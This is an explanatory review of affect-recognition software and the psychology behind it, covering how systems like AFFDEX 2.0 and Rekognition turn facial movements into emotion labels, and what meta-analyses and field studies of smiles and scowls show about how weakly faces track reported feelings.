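# Affect recognition by machine: the scientific case against reading emotions from faces, bodies and physiological signals

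## What affect recognition systems do and what they assume

Affect recognition is the use of software to infer a person's emotion, mood or stress from signals that a device can measure. Vendors also call it "emotion AI" or "emotion recognition". Most systems use images of the face, though some use posture and gait, and others use bodily signals such as heart rate or sweating. The output is usually a word, such as "angry" or "happy", with a number beside it. Advertisers use the software to gauge how viewers respond to a commercial, and carmakers use it to monitor drivers. *The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop* (Shen, 2026) lists job interviews, classrooms and airport security as other settings where it is used.

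Critics of the technology mostly accept that a camera can detect a lowered brow, but they dispute what can be inferred from it. People may lower their brows because they are angry, because the screen is too bright, or because a column of figures does not add up. Whether anyone could tell these causes apart from the face alone is first a question about human beings, and psychologists were arguing over it long before webcams existed.

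Most systems return an emotion category from a short list. Some also return valence and arousal, two scales for how pleasant or unpleasant a state is and how activated the person is. Anger and fear score similarly on both scales because both are unpleasant and highly activated. *SeetaPsych v1.0* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a free toolkit for psychologists that gives both kinds of output. The toolkit takes one face image 256 pixels square and returns probabilities for seven expressions (neutral, anger, disgust, fear, happy, sad and surprise), probabilities for 16 facial movements, and a value each for valence and arousal. It also estimates heart rate from video, using slight changes in skin colour as blood pulses through the face.

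### From a webcam frame to an emotion word

Suppose a webcam records a woman at her desk with her brows drawn together. Products differ in how they process that frame, but *AFFDEX 2.0* (Bishay, Preston and colleagues, 2022) describes one commercial system, from Affectiva and its Swedish owner, Smart Eye, in enough detail to follow the frame through it.

A neural network, a program trained on examples, finds the face and draws a box around it. A second network locates four landmarks in the box: the outer corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the chin. The software uses these to calculate how the head is turned. It then straightens the face, scales it to a fixed size and passes it to two more networks, which estimate the facial movements present. Other tools use many more landmarks, and SeetaPsych can place 280.

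The standard notation for those movements is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks facial movement down into action units, each a visible movement that a particular muscle or group of muscles produces. Action unit 4 is the lowering of the brow, and action unit 12 is the pull on the lip corners that makes a smile. People who code faces by hand train for weeks and then work through video frame by frame, which is why engineers wanted to automate the job. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) stress in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the evidence on faces, that FACS is purely descriptive. A coder who records action unit 4 makes no claim about why the brow lowered.

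AFFDEX 2.0 scores 20 such movements. Bishay and colleagues built the detectors from about 55,000 videos of people in more than 90 countries watching advertisements, in which trained FACS coders had marked the movements. They set each detector to report a movement in about 2 percent of the cases where it was absent. The woman at her desk might get a high score on action unit 4 and low scores on the others. Up to this point the software has described a picture, and a human coder could check the description against it.

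The software then multiplies the movement scores by a set of weights, adds them up, and labels the total "anger", "fear" or "joy". For anger, a lowered brow, lip corners pulled down and lips pressed together raise the total, while a raised brow or a smile lowers it. If none of the seven emotions it covers is active, the output is "neutral". This step adds no new measurement, so the weights are the only basis for inferring a state of mind from muscle movements. Bishay and colleagues derived the weights from EMFACS, a list by Friesen, Ekman and others of the movements that go with each emotion, and cite it as an unpublished manuscript from 1983.

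Such lists do not agree. Barrett and colleagues give the EMFACS recipe for anger as lowered brow, raised upper lid, tightened lids and tightened lips, and only the lowered brow also appears in the AFFDEX 2.0 example. Some business partners of the earlier AFFDEX used the lowered brow alone as a score for confusion, so the same movement on the same face would have counted towards anger in one column and as confusion in another. The confusion detector in version 2.0 responds to any of six combinations of movements. Bishay and colleagues found the six by comparing people who watched 19 confusing advertisements with people who watched 21 others, so the choice of advertisement stands in for the viewer's confusion. Valence is also a new name for facial movements, since AFFDEX 2.0 calculates it by setting "positive" movements such as the smile against "negative" ones such as the lowered brow.

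Many systems have no separate step that translates facial movements into an emotion. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit in which a network turns the aligned face into a long list of numerical features, and a single layer converts these into one of eight emotions. The network also outputs action units, but these play no part in choosing the emotion. Version 2.0 of the toolkit detected action units and had no emotion output. The emotion layer was trained on AffectNet, a collection of about a million face images with emotion labels. The link between face and emotion was therefore made before training, when annotators looked at pictures of strangers and picked a word for each. The images these systems use can be very poor. *OpenAHBU* (2026) describes a tool that sorts faces into seven expressions from a grey image 48 pixels square.

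*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) explains that action unit detection usually allows several units to be present at once. An emotion classifier like the one in OpenFace 3.0 instead outputs exactly one emotion, even when the person feels none or more than one.

The newest systems use models that take images and text together and write an explanation before the answer. *Facial-R1* (2025) shows one such model's output for a face with a slightly uneven mouth. The model identifies action unit 14, calls it a "hallmark of contempt" and concludes that the face shows contempt. For the same face, a general-purpose model described the mouth as symmetrical and returned "neutral". The first model equates a movement with a feeling in plausible prose, whereas AFFDEX 2.0 does so with a stored weight.

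AWS's *Emotion*, a reference page for Rekognition, the image-analysis service of Amazon Web Services, lists the possible outputs as HAPPY, SAD, ANGRY, CONFUSED, DISGUSTED, SURPRISED, CALM, FEAR and UNKNOWN, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. Where a network has learned from labelled pictures, this confidence reflects how well a picture matches those that annotators gave the same label. "ANGRY, 95" is easily misread as a 95 percent chance that the person is angry, but a face can match the label well when the person feels no anger. Amazon itself cautions that the output is "not a determination of the person's internal emotional state", and gives the example of someone who pretends to be sad. Rekognition also has a separate field, documented in AWS's *Smile*, for whether the face is smiling. It reports smiles and happiness in the same format, a value with a confidence, although only the smile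 is visible in the picture. The artist Shen built an installation about this confusion. Its screen shows a detector's confidence that a person is standing there, with the word "Happy" next to the percentage.

### Where the menu of emotions came from

The short list of emotions in these products goes back to Charles Darwin, who published *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* in November 1872 as a sequel to *The Descent of Man*. *Introduction to the special collection* (Louise Barrett, 2022) recounts that Darwin aimed to show that even the most human characteristics derive from animals. He took his facial configurations from drawings by the anatomist Charles Bell and from photographs by the French physician Duchenne, who produced the faces by running electric current through his sitters' muscles. Barrett and colleagues remark that Darwin stipulated these expressions rather than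 discovering them. He did write to colleagues around the world to ask whether his descriptions held there, but his questions already named the emotion each face was supposed to express.

In the early 1960s Ekman revived the idea. He and his colleagues showed viewers a large set of photographs by the psychologist Silvan Tomkins, in which actors posed what they took to be the expressions of nine emotions, and kept the ones that viewers matched with the expected word. They dropped contempt, interest and shame because viewers did not label those poses consistently, which left anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Barrett and colleagues call the focus on these six accidental, since they were not chosen on the basis of any theory. Ekman later took his research to New Guinea, among people with little exposure to the West, and with Friesen he turned an earlier catalogue of facial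 movements by the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö into FACS.

Affective computing takes its name from *Affective Computing* (1997), in which Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for machines that recognise and respond to emotion. In 2009 she and Rana el Kaliouby founded Affectiva. Larger companies followed, including Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft offered developers an emotion service on the ground that emotions are "universally communicated with particular facial expressions", a statement quoted by Barrett and colleagues. In June 2022 it closed the feature to new customers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* gives among the reasons that there is no consensus on a definition of "emotions" and that the link between face and feeling does not generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups.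 Amazon has kept its version. The scholar Kate Crawford describes this history as a continuation of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from outward appearance.

### What a scowl means, on three theories

Whether the renaming step could ever be sound depends on what faces do, and psychologists disagree about that. A scowl is a good test case because every theory covers it.

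Basic emotion theory, the view most people connect with Ekman, holds that some emotions evolved and that each has a characteristic expression. Ekman described a facial theme for the whole anger family: brows lowered and drawn together, upper eyelid raised, lips tightened. In an early formulation from 1980, he held that when people feel an emotion and do not disguise it, their faces look the same whoever they are. So an angry person should scowl unless something interferes, such as a display rule (a social convention about who may show what to whom) or a deliberate effort to keep a straight face. People also scowl without being angry, and the theory has to explain those scowls by something other than anger. Later versions treat the scowl as a prototype, a typical pattern that real instances of anger vary around but still resemble enough to be identified.

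Commercial software tends to assume something cruder than basic emotion theory, whose proponents also deny that feelings and facial expressions match one to one. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, two of the theory's current defenders, wrote in 2017, in a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial or vocal cues and "any and every experience of emotion". They had gone further in *Debate* (Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, 2015), a written exchange with their opponents, where they accept that expressive movements vary with the person and the context and are only weakly tied to felt experience. They also want researchers to study how voice, gaze, posture and touch unfold over time, and they say that gratitude has no distinctive facial expression. Someone who accepts this form of basic emotion theory can still think a single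 webcam frame is a poor basis for naming a person's emotion.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, the first author of the 2019 review, defends the theory of constructed emotion. On her account, "anger" names a category of very different episodes. The brain constructs each one to fit the situation, using past experience and the emotion concepts a person has learned in a particular culture. Angry people may scowl, smile, cry or sit very still, and none of these is the true expression of anger. The theory therefore predicts that scowls will be an unreliable sign of anger and will occur in many other states, such as concentration. A scowl may still mean something definite to someone who knows the situation, but a classifier that receives only the face lacks that information, however well it is trained.

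James Russell, whose view is close to Barrett's, offers an explanation for some of this variation. In the 2015 exchange, he suggests that frightened people's eyes may widen because they are looking for a way out. If so, the widening is caused by looking, so it should be absent when a frightened person has nothing to look for and present when someone calmly searches a room.

Alan Fridlund's behavioral ecology view explains facial displays without emotion, as moves in a negotiation. A threatening face signals that "I may attack if you do not alter your behavior". A person might make that face without being angry, or be furious and not make it. An old objection to such theories is that an animal that announces its intentions is like a card player who shows his hand. Fridlund answers that the display marks a possible next step without committing anyone to it, which is easier and safer for both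 parties than a fight. Andrea Scarantino, who moderated the exchange, asked why one must choose, given that emotions involve a readiness to act and a face could express both. Keltner and Cordaro think that feeling and intention usually do go together. Fridlund replies that people have stretched "emotion" until it fits any theory, including his own, and that he knows of no scientific method for confirming that happiness is present or absent. If he is right, software might still learn to predict what a scowling person will do next, but "angry" would be the wrong label for that prediction.

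The three views differ most clearly on what to expect from an angry person alone in a room. Basic emotion theory suggests that the scowl should be plainest there, since there is nobody to hide it from. On Fridlund's view, a scowl serves little purpose without a real or imagined audience. Barrett would want to know more about the person and the occasion. A failed prediction is hard to hold against any of them, though, and Russell makes this criticism of display rules in particular. He argues that if a researcher invokes a display rule only after the expected face has failed to appear, no observation could count against the theory.

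### From the signal back to the feeling

Barrett and colleagues, five researchers from psychology, neuroscience and computer science, tried to avoid this dispute. They state that their review is not a "referendum" on the basic emotion view. It examines what they call the common view, that certain emotions each have a distinctive facial configuration and that other people can therefore reliably infer the emotion from the face. They ask whether the evidence for this is strong enough for companies, courts, schools and security agencies to rely on it as they do. The review covers what faces do during emotion and what observers infer from them, in adults from industrialised and remote societies and in infants and children. It also covers the facial movements of people born blind. It keeps to the six familiar emotions because popular belief and research both centre on them. A database search for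 those six words with "facial expression" returned over 700 entries, against fewer than 70 for a similar search on love, shame, contempt and a few others.

Barrett is a party to the theoretical dispute, but not all her co-authors share her theory. Ralph Adolphs takes a functional approach, which defines emotions by what they are for. He and Seth Pollak also cite their own earlier experiments, which relied on posed photographs, as examples of the practice they criticise.

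The review's basic idea is that anyone who sees a smile and concludes that the person is happy has made a reverse inference, from an observed signal back to its supposed cause. In symbols the conclusion is a conditional probability, p(emotion | signal), the probability of the emotion given the signal. Experiments often measure the opposite quantity, p(signal | emotion), by putting people into an emotional state and counting how often the expected face appears. The two are easy to confuse and can be very far apart. Bayes' rule connects them:

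p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) / p(scowl)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the woman at her desk is angry in 10 moments out of 100. If she scowls in 30 percent of her angry moments and 10 percent of the others, she scowls 3 times in anger and 9 times otherwise, so p(anger | scowl) is 3 out of 12, or 25 percent. If she scowled in 80 percent of her angry moments, it would rise to 8 out of 17, still under half. But if she scowled in 30 percent of her angry moments and only 1 percent of the others, about three scowls in four would come from anger. When an emotion is uncommon, how well an expression indicates it depends more on how rarely the expression occurs without the emotion than on how often it occurs with it.

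Barrett and colleagues set four criteria that a facial configuration must meet to count as the expression of an emotion, including reliability, specificity and generalizability. Reliability is how often the signal appears when the emotion is present. They grade it using thresholds from earlier work by Haidt and Keltner: 70 to 90 percent is strong evidence, 40 to 69 percent moderate, and 20 to 39 percent weak. A high rate can mislead, because someone who scowls all day will also scowl when angry. Specificity is how consistently the signal is absent when the emotion is absent. A scowl fails this criterion if it also accompanies confusion, hunger or an attempt to intimidate. Generalizability is whether the pattern holds across studies, in daily life as well as the laboratory, and in different populations. This matters for a product that a company trains on one population and sells to another.

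Most experiments test only whether the expected face appears more often than chance. A signal must pass this much weaker test to carry any information about the emotion, but passing is far from enough to identify the emotion from the face. The woman in the first set of figures scowls three times as often when angry as when not. A study of decent size would easily detect that difference, yet software that returned "angry" at every scowl would still be wrong nine times out of twelve. Chance also depends on the design of the experiment. When people label 51 different faces, chance is about 2 percent, so a success rate of 10 percent would be well above it. In the review's terms, a correlation of .20 to .39 between scowling and anger means that people sometimes scowl in anger but not most of the time, and that other, unmeasured causes are at work.

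The fourth criterion, validity, is whether the person is really in the state that the signal is supposed to show. Barrett and colleagues grade the evidence on the other three criteria and say that researchers almost never address validity. It is hard to test partly because a researcher who wants to find out whether a scowl expresses anger has to know by some other means that the person is angry, and every other means also involves human judgment. The researcher may assume that an insult makes people angry, or may ask onlookers. Most often the researcher asks the people themselves what they feel and compares their answers with their facial movements.

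## Studies of what faces do when people report an emotion

Psychologists call this kind of comparison a production study, because it concerns the faces people make, not how others read them. Such studies are scarce. In *How and Why Emotions are Expressed*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Nikolic, Kret and colleagues (2026) point out that most research on expression has dealt with observers. One obstacle is the labour, since a trained coder needs 30 to 45 minutes to score five seconds of video with FACS, according to Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), who filmed 163 people recalling pleasant events for *More than just smiling*.

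In a typical experiment, a camera records participants' faces while they view something meant to evoke an emotion, such as a photograph of a snake or a sad film clip. Coders note which action units appear in the recording, and the researchers compare those movements with whatever evidence they have that the participant was in the intended state. They can count how often the predicted expression appeared, or calculate whether stronger feelings went with stronger expressions.

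The trigger is nearly always a textbook case of the emotion, which Barrett and colleagues think limits what the results can show. A photograph of a snake may frighten people, but their reactions to it reveal little about what their faces do while they wait for a medical result. Coders miss muscle contractions too small to see. Electrodes on the skin detect these, but a person will tolerate only a few on the face at once. Barrett and colleagues found 123 studies that used electrodes, most of which recorded from no more than six muscles. None of them followed people's faces in everyday life.

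### The criterion problem

Doctors can check a quick test for an infection against a laboratory culture, but emotion researchers have no comparable criterion for anger or any other emotion. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the candidates. Blood pressure can rise, fall or stay level in anger, and it also rises in other emotions. Patterns of brain activity that distinguish anger from fear in one study do not reappear in the next. Validating even a promising bodily marker would be circular, because researchers would already have to know when people are angry to show that the marker accompanies anger.

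When a study relies on someone's judgment of what a subject feels, that judgment is often the scientist's own. In 1983 Stenberg, Campos and Emde gave babies a cookie, took it away and left it in plain sight out of reach. The babies scowled, and the researchers concluded that seven-month-olds can express anger. But nothing in the experiment showed that the babies were angry, and they may have been confused or upset. Campos and his team later decided that the same movements went with distress in general. Another group watched 20-week-old fetuses knit their brows during ultrasound scans and described this as an expression of distress, although the mothers were at rest and nothing was disturbing the fetuses. In both cases the researchers inferred the emotion partly from the facial movements whose meaning they were supposed to be testing.

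It is also a problem to assume that a situation produces a certain feeling, because people do not all react to the same event in the same way. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) makes this point. Some viewers find a sad film tedious, and if their faces stay blank, researchers who assume they felt sad will wrongly record sadness without a sad expression.

Researchers can instead ask onlookers what the participant seems to feel. This works only if the onlookers have evidence besides the face, such as tone of voice or knowledge of what has just happened. Otherwise they will call a scowling person angry because of the scowl, which guarantees that face and emotion agree.

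Self-report, the usual choice, at least comes from the person who has the feeling, but it is shaped by memory, by beliefs about how one ought to feel, and by the few words on the questionnaire. People with alexithymia have great difficulty putting feelings into words. Barrett and colleagues add that a person can be in an emotional state without noticing it. Ralph Adolphs, who co-wrote that review, has since gone further. As Nikolic and colleagues summarise his 2026 article, he proposes that expressions are largely independent of conscious emotional experience, which lets him attribute emotions to infants and animals without deciding whether they feel anything.

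If Adolphs is right, a poor match between faces and self-reports shows only that faces fail to express what people can report, and faces may still express emotion. That distinction is important scientifically, but it is less useful to an employer who has bought software to find out how the staff feel, because the employer wanted to know something close to what the staff would say.

### How often the predicted face appears

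Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled the available production studies for the six familiar emotions. Barrett and colleagues relied on earlier published versions of this analysis. The 2018 version covered 47 studies and 3,599 people. The predicted face appeared in 19 percent of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 15 to 25 percent across the emotions. In a smaller version from 2017, people made the predicted face more often than chance for every emotion except fear.

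For the strictest of the three averages in the 2021 article, Durán and Fernández-Dols used only studies that had coded the face with FACS and counted only complete expressions. For anger, this would require the predicted movements of the brow, eyelids and lips together. The average co-occurrence was .13, so the full predicted face appeared in roughly 13 of every 100 emotional episodes. When they also included partial expressions and other coding systems, the average rose to .23. A person who only lowered the brow could then count as showing anger. This looser rule detects more angry people, but it must also include more people who are squinting or thinking, because a lowered brow alone has more possible causes than the whole pattern.

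The third figure, .30, is a correlation between how strong an emotion people reported and how strongly they showed the predicted expression. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect positive relation. Because .30 is not a percentage of people, it can't be read as an improvement on .23. Its square, 9 percent, is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

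By Barrett and colleagues' thresholds, 13 percent is too low to count as even weak evidence for reliability, and 23 percent only just counts as weak evidence. The match was closest for disgust and poorest for surprise. Results also varied between samples by more than sampling error would explain, so the averages may combine some situations in which faces follow feelings fairly well with others in which they hardly do.

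Could bad measurement be hiding a close relation? Random error in either measure does pull a correlation towards zero, and a standard formula says by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the face scores × reliability of the reports)

Reliability in this formula means the consistency of a measure, from 0 to 1, not the share of angry people who scowl. Expert FACS coders agree at about .80 on single action units. If the self-reports had a consistency of .70, a figure chosen only for illustration, a true correlation of .40 would show up as .30. For a true correlation of .90 to shrink that far, the reports would need a consistency of about .14, which is close to noise. Random error can make a modest link look somewhat weaker, but it is unlikely to have hidden a strong one. The formula does not cover systematic error, such as participants reporting the feeling they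 think the film was meant to give them.

Researchers who score faces with software instead of human coders also find that the link between felt and shown emotion is stronger for some emotions than others. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), the correlation was .43 for joy, .28 for anxiety and a non-significant .14 for sadness.

### A large effect that makes a poor test

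Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, accepted the numbers in the meta-analysis but drew the opposite conclusion. They estimated that the association between emotion and face was up to one and a half times as strong as the typical result in social psychology, and stronger than 76 percent of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They considered this robust evidence for the link.

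They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had left designs that follow one person over time out of the main analyses. Comparisons between people mix the link between feeling and expression with differences in how expressive people are and how they use rating scales. Suppose one participant has a lively face but gives low ratings, while another has a still face but gives high ones. Feeling and expression will look unrelated or even opposed across the two, even if each smiles more when happier. Comparing each person only with themselves removes those differences, and may be more relevant for software that monitors one driver or worker over weeks.

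The other disputed exclusion was of studies of amusement, which Durán and Fernández-Dols kept out of their main analysis of happiness. Amused people smile a great deal, so including them would have raised the figure. Whether they should be included depends on whether amusement is a form of happiness or a separate pleasant emotion, which cannot be settled statistically. The rate of smiling among happy people will differ between an audience at a comedy and people who have just heard that a relative is out of danger.

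Durán and Fernández-Dols asked a different question from the one their critics answered. They started from the claim that each basic emotion produces a facial signal, which would give the science of emotion a foundation if it were true. Comparing the effect with the average in social psychology does little to support that claim, because the average effect is small. If not even part of the predicted face appears in about three emotional episodes in four, the emotion does not regularly produce it. The two groups also use "reliably" differently. Witkower and colleagues mean that the association is real and turns up consistently, while Durán and Fernández-Dols mean that the signal can be counted on to occur when the emotion does. Dawel and colleagues, who cite both sides, describe the relation as better than chance but weak and variable.

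An effect can be large by the standards of social psychology and still be useless for telling what one person feels. The calculation for the woman at her desk can be repeated with the measured average of 23 percent in place of the invented rate of scowling in anger. If that average holds for anger, and 100 of the 1,000 moments in a working week are angry, then 23 of the angry moments bring a scowl. How well a scowl indicates anger then depends on how many of the other 900 moments also bring one. The rates in the first column of this table are invented for illustration.

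| Scowl rate when not angry | Scowls without anger | Chance that a scowl means anger | Correlation between scowling and anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | about 3 | 89% | .43 |
| 5% | 45 | 34% | .21 |
| 10% | 90 | 20% | .12 |

In the middle row, a scowl is more than four times as common in anger as outside it. The correlation is .21, about the size of the average effect that Witkower and colleagues used as their benchmark. Yet two scowls in three come from something other than anger, and 77 of the 100 angry moments include no scowl. If the scowl rate outside anger were 10 percent, four scowls in five would come from something other than anger. A scowl would indicate anger nine times in ten only if the person almost never scowled for any other reason.

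The result also depends on how common anger is. If the person were angry half the time, the figure in the middle row would be 82 percent instead of 34. Experiments often come close to this, with one block of clips meant to anger people and another meant to leave them calm. Faces that look informative in such an experiment may be poor evidence of anger in an office, where anger is rarer.

The figures in the first column are invented because hardly anyone has measured the false positive rate, meaning how often the face appears when the emotion is absent. Most published production studies omit it, and Barrett and colleagues say that is why the meta-analyses could give no overall estimate of specificity. The rate is missing partly because researchers predict a face for an emotion, evoke the emotion and then look for that face. *Are smiles a sign of happiness?* (Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols,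 2014) calls this a kind of confirmatory bias, because faces that nobody predicted are treated as noise.

### Smiles and audiences

Of all expressions, the smile has the best evidence from outside the laboratory, and it is where the rival theories disagree most clearly. Researchers have paid special attention to the Duchenne smile, in which the lip corners and cheeks rise and wrinkles form at the outer corners of the eyes. Many took it to be the mark of real enjoyment. Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people produced it on request without being happy, and others in which it signaled friendliness or submission.

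If smiles express happiness, happy people should smile whether or not anyone is looking, whereas Fridlund's behavioral ecology view predicts that they smile mainly at other people. In 1979 the psychologists Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston watched bowlers who had just made a strike. The bowlers smiled on 42 percent of occasions when they were interacting with others and on 4 percent when they were not. Fernández-Dols and a colleague later studied Olympic gold medallists at the awards ceremony. The medallists smiled for up to 76 percent of the time while receiving the medal or greeting the crowd, but for 10 percent while waiting behind the podium and 3 percent during the anthem. Medallists who later described their feelings reported about the same happiness throughout.

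Fridlund showed people a pleasant videotape, either alone or with a friend. According to the summary in *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing*, company predicted their smiles better than their happiness did.

In *The Thrill of Victory and the Agony of Defeat*, Matsumoto and Willingham (2006) used photographs from the judo competition at the 2004 Athens Olympics to argue that the earlier studies were flawed. Of 40 fighters who had just won a gold or bronze medal match, 29 showed Duchenne smiles. Matsumoto and Willingham argued that expressions in the first moments after a victory appear too quickly for the audience to have shaped them.

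They also compared sighted athletes with blind athletes at the Paralympic Games, about half of whom had been blind from birth. According to the World Economic Forum's *This is what the Olympics tell us about human emotion* (2016), the researchers looked at more than 4,800 photographs and found that the two groups produced the same kinds of expression. This is good evidence that people can learn to smile without seeing a smile. The comparison does not show how often happy people smile, and blind athletes can still smile for an audience they can hear.

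Crivelli and colleagues responded to the Athens study by filming judo fighters instead of relying on photographs. They objected that a sports photographer had chosen what to shoot in Athens, and that Matsumoto and Willingham had analysed only 190 of his 2,735 pictures. Crivelli's team filmed 55 winners at the 2010 Spanish under-23 championship and coded every movement in the seven seconds after the match ended. Thirteen winners smiled, and eight of those smiles were Duchenne smiles. Four of the 13 gold medallists showed a Duchenne smile. The most common movements were an open mouth, in 46 fighters, and a lowered head, in 34, which probably had more to do with exhaustion and straightening the uniform than with joy.

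In a second study, Crivelli and colleagues used commercial recordings of 119 fighters from 29 countries, all of whom had won by ippon, the throw or hold that ends a match at once. Within five seconds, 25 of them produced a Duchenne smile. Across both studies, 31 of the 33 Duchenne smiles came while the fighter was facing the audience and gesturing to it. In the second study, the odds of a Duchenne smile were almost six times higher for fighters interacting with the audience than for those who were not. The odds were about 2.6 times as high for fighters who had won a medal rather than a preliminary match, but that estimate just missed statistical significance.

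Crivelli and colleagues counted gestures of triumph towards the crowd as social interaction, but a fighter may throw up his arms because he is overjoyed. In that case, interaction is partly a measure of joy, and a statistical model cannot separate the two. The podium study is less open to this objection, because the schedule of the ceremony, not the athlete, determines when there is an official to greet. A defender of basic emotion theory could still say that convention requires a solemn face during the anthem, but a rule against smiling while waiting behind a podium is harder to find.

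The fighters' own reports are less decisive than the counts. Twenty medallists from the Spanish championship rated their feelings from 0 to 7 shortly after their final matches. Those who had shown a Duchenne smile rated their happiness 6.3 on average, and the others rated it 5.3. The difference was not significant, but it was in the direction basic emotion theory predicts, and a sample of 20 is too small to rule out a real effect. Crivelli and colleagues acknowledge this risk but hold that the overlap between the groups supports their conclusion. Their data do show that, minutes after winning a medal, fighters who had not produced the smile that is supposed to go with happiness still rated their happiness 5.3 out of 7 on average.

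The gap between 29 in 40 and 4 in 13 is still large when the comparison includes only winners of medal matches. The difference between still photographs and continuous video may explain much of it. A photographer waits for the expressive moment, while a fixed window of video also includes the moments when little happens. Most affect recognition systems analyze faces from a running camera, so the video studies are closer to how these systems are used.

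### Posed and spontaneous faces

People are much better at making the expected face when asked to. Barrett and colleagues describe two such studies. In one, college students in Canada and Gabon read dictionary definitions of ten emotions, practised in front of a mirror and then posed each emotion so that their friends would recognise it. In the other, students in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States heard a short story, such as one about being insulted, and acted out the response. Students across cultures made similar poses, with moderate to strong evidence of a shared pose for anger, fear and surprise, weaker evidence for happiness, and still weaker evidence for disgust and sadness.

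The order is nearly reversed for spontaneous faces. In the 2021 meta-analysis, the predicted face was most common in disgust and least common in surprise. In the 2017 version, fear was the only emotion for which the predicted face appeared no more often than chance in people who were meant to be feeling it, although students in several countries agree on a wide-eyed gasp when they pose fear.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that people who pose are acting on beliefs about expression, which need not match their own behaviour. Telling people to make themselves clear to friends also matters, because it prompts them to signal an emotion rather than feel one. A physical difference may also contribute. Dawel and colleagues describe patients with a form of facial paralysis who can smile when a doctor asks them to, but not in response to something pleasant. In patients with another form, something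 pleasant brings out a smile that they cannot make on purpose. The two kinds of smile must therefore depend on nerve pathways that are at least partly separate. In most people the two systems work together, which is one reason Dawel and colleagues think that an uncontrolled readout of feeling is rare.

In the 1920s, the American psychologist Carney Landis found that spontaneous faces differ from posed ones. He exposed people to music, odours and electric shocks, and also had them pose emotions. Their spontaneous faces varied greatly from person to person, according to *From seeing to showing* (2026), a review of research on how the brain produces expressions. Posed faces, including actors' portrayals, nonetheless became the standard material for experiments on how people read emotion. Dawel and colleagues object that a posed face cannot test whether expressions follow feelings, because there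 is no feeling to compare it with.

*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) reviews 15 studies of spontaneous expressions and finds them broadly consistent across cultures, especially for happiness, sadness and fear. How often and how intensely people show them varies. One study of 12 countries found more brow furrowing in more individualist cultures, and people from East Asia tended to tone down their expressions. This consistency is compatible with the low rates in the meta-analyses. If happy people smile in only a minority of their happy moments, they may do so in much the same way across cultures, and a smile would be equally poor evidence of happiness in each.

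The comparison covers only countries in regular contact with one another. The strongest test of the claim that these expressions evolved would be to film people in small, remote societies while they felt emotions. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues found no study that had done this. Ekman photographed the Fore of Papua New Guinea in daily life in the 1960s, but he assigned an emotion to each face himself, based on what he knew of the situation. He also asked some of them to show the face they would make in a series of stories. When 34 American students picked one of six words for each of these poses, 73 percent chose the intended word for happiness, 51 percent for anger, 27 percent for surprise and 18 percent for fear. Guessing would have given about 17 percent.

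### Pleasant emotions with and without a smile

Six emotions are a small sample, and only one of them is clearly pleasant. Manokara and colleagues studied 22 positive emotions, including pride, relief, hope, awe, schadenfreude and amae, a Japanese word for the pleasure of depending on someone's indulgence. Their 163 participants were Dutch speakers aged 18 to 34, and most were women. Each participant sat alone in front of a camera and described a real event for each emotion. They then watched their recordings and picked the two to five seconds in which they thought they had shown the emotion most strongly. This left 3,541 clips.

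The researchers used a commercial program, FaceReader, to score 25 facial actions in each clip. As a check, one certified coder scored 264 of the clips by hand, which took about 200 hours. The program agreed well enough with the coder on only 10 of the 25 actions, so the researchers dropped the rest. The remaining 10 do not include the lowered brow, which many formulas for anger depend on.

People who talk to a camera about pleasant memories smile a lot whatever the memory is, so a high rate of smiling during pride would mean little by itself. To account for this base rate, Manokara and colleagues asked whether an action was more common in one emotion than in the whole set of 22. Five emotions (admiration, amae, awe, being moved and feeling respected) had no distinctive action. Nine had distinctive actions that did not include a smile, such as raised brows for hope and inspiration, a raised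 chin for determination, and closed eyes and raised cheeks for sexual desire. Smiling was more common in the other eight, including amusement, elation and triumph, than in the whole set.

Some of these patterns occurred with only one emotion, and others with two. Hope and inspiration both came with raised brows, and tenderness and triumph both came with a smile and raised cheeks. The study therefore gives some support to the view that facial expressions can distinguish more emotions than the traditional six. It is also evidence against the old proposal that every pleasant emotion comes with a Duchenne smile.

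The differences are small, as Manokara and colleagues say. The strongest link in their results is between amusement and raised cheeks. Cheeks rose in 90 percent of the amusement clips, 28 percent more often than in the whole set, which implies an overall rate of about 70 percent. If all 22 emotions are equally likely, the chance that someone is feeling amusement is 4.5 percent before one sees the face and 5.8 percent after one sees the cheeks rise. For determination, the raised chin occurred only 4 percent more often than usual, so seeing it would barely change the estimate. A combination of several actions would do better than one, but the researchers caution that actions in the same clip may have occurred one after another.

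The method may have biased the results in either direction. The participants chose the clips and may have favoured moments that fitted their idea of what pride or relief looks like, which would make the patterns look clearer than they are. The camera may also have made them restrain themselves, and some emotions may be visible in ways that the 10 actions could not capture, such as tears when someone is moved or an expanded chest in pride. The participants were recalling past events, and their ratings of sexual desire, schadenfreude and sensory pleasure during the recall were not significantly above the middle of the scale. The camera may therefore have recorded little of these three feelings.

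Manokara and colleagues expect faces to differ more between pleasant and unpleasant emotions than among pleasant ones. They mention an analysis of posed faces in which frowning was 200 percent more likely in anger than in the other basic emotions. The largest such increase they found among spontaneous expressions of pleasure was 28 percent.

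## Studies of what observers read in a face, across cultures and contexts

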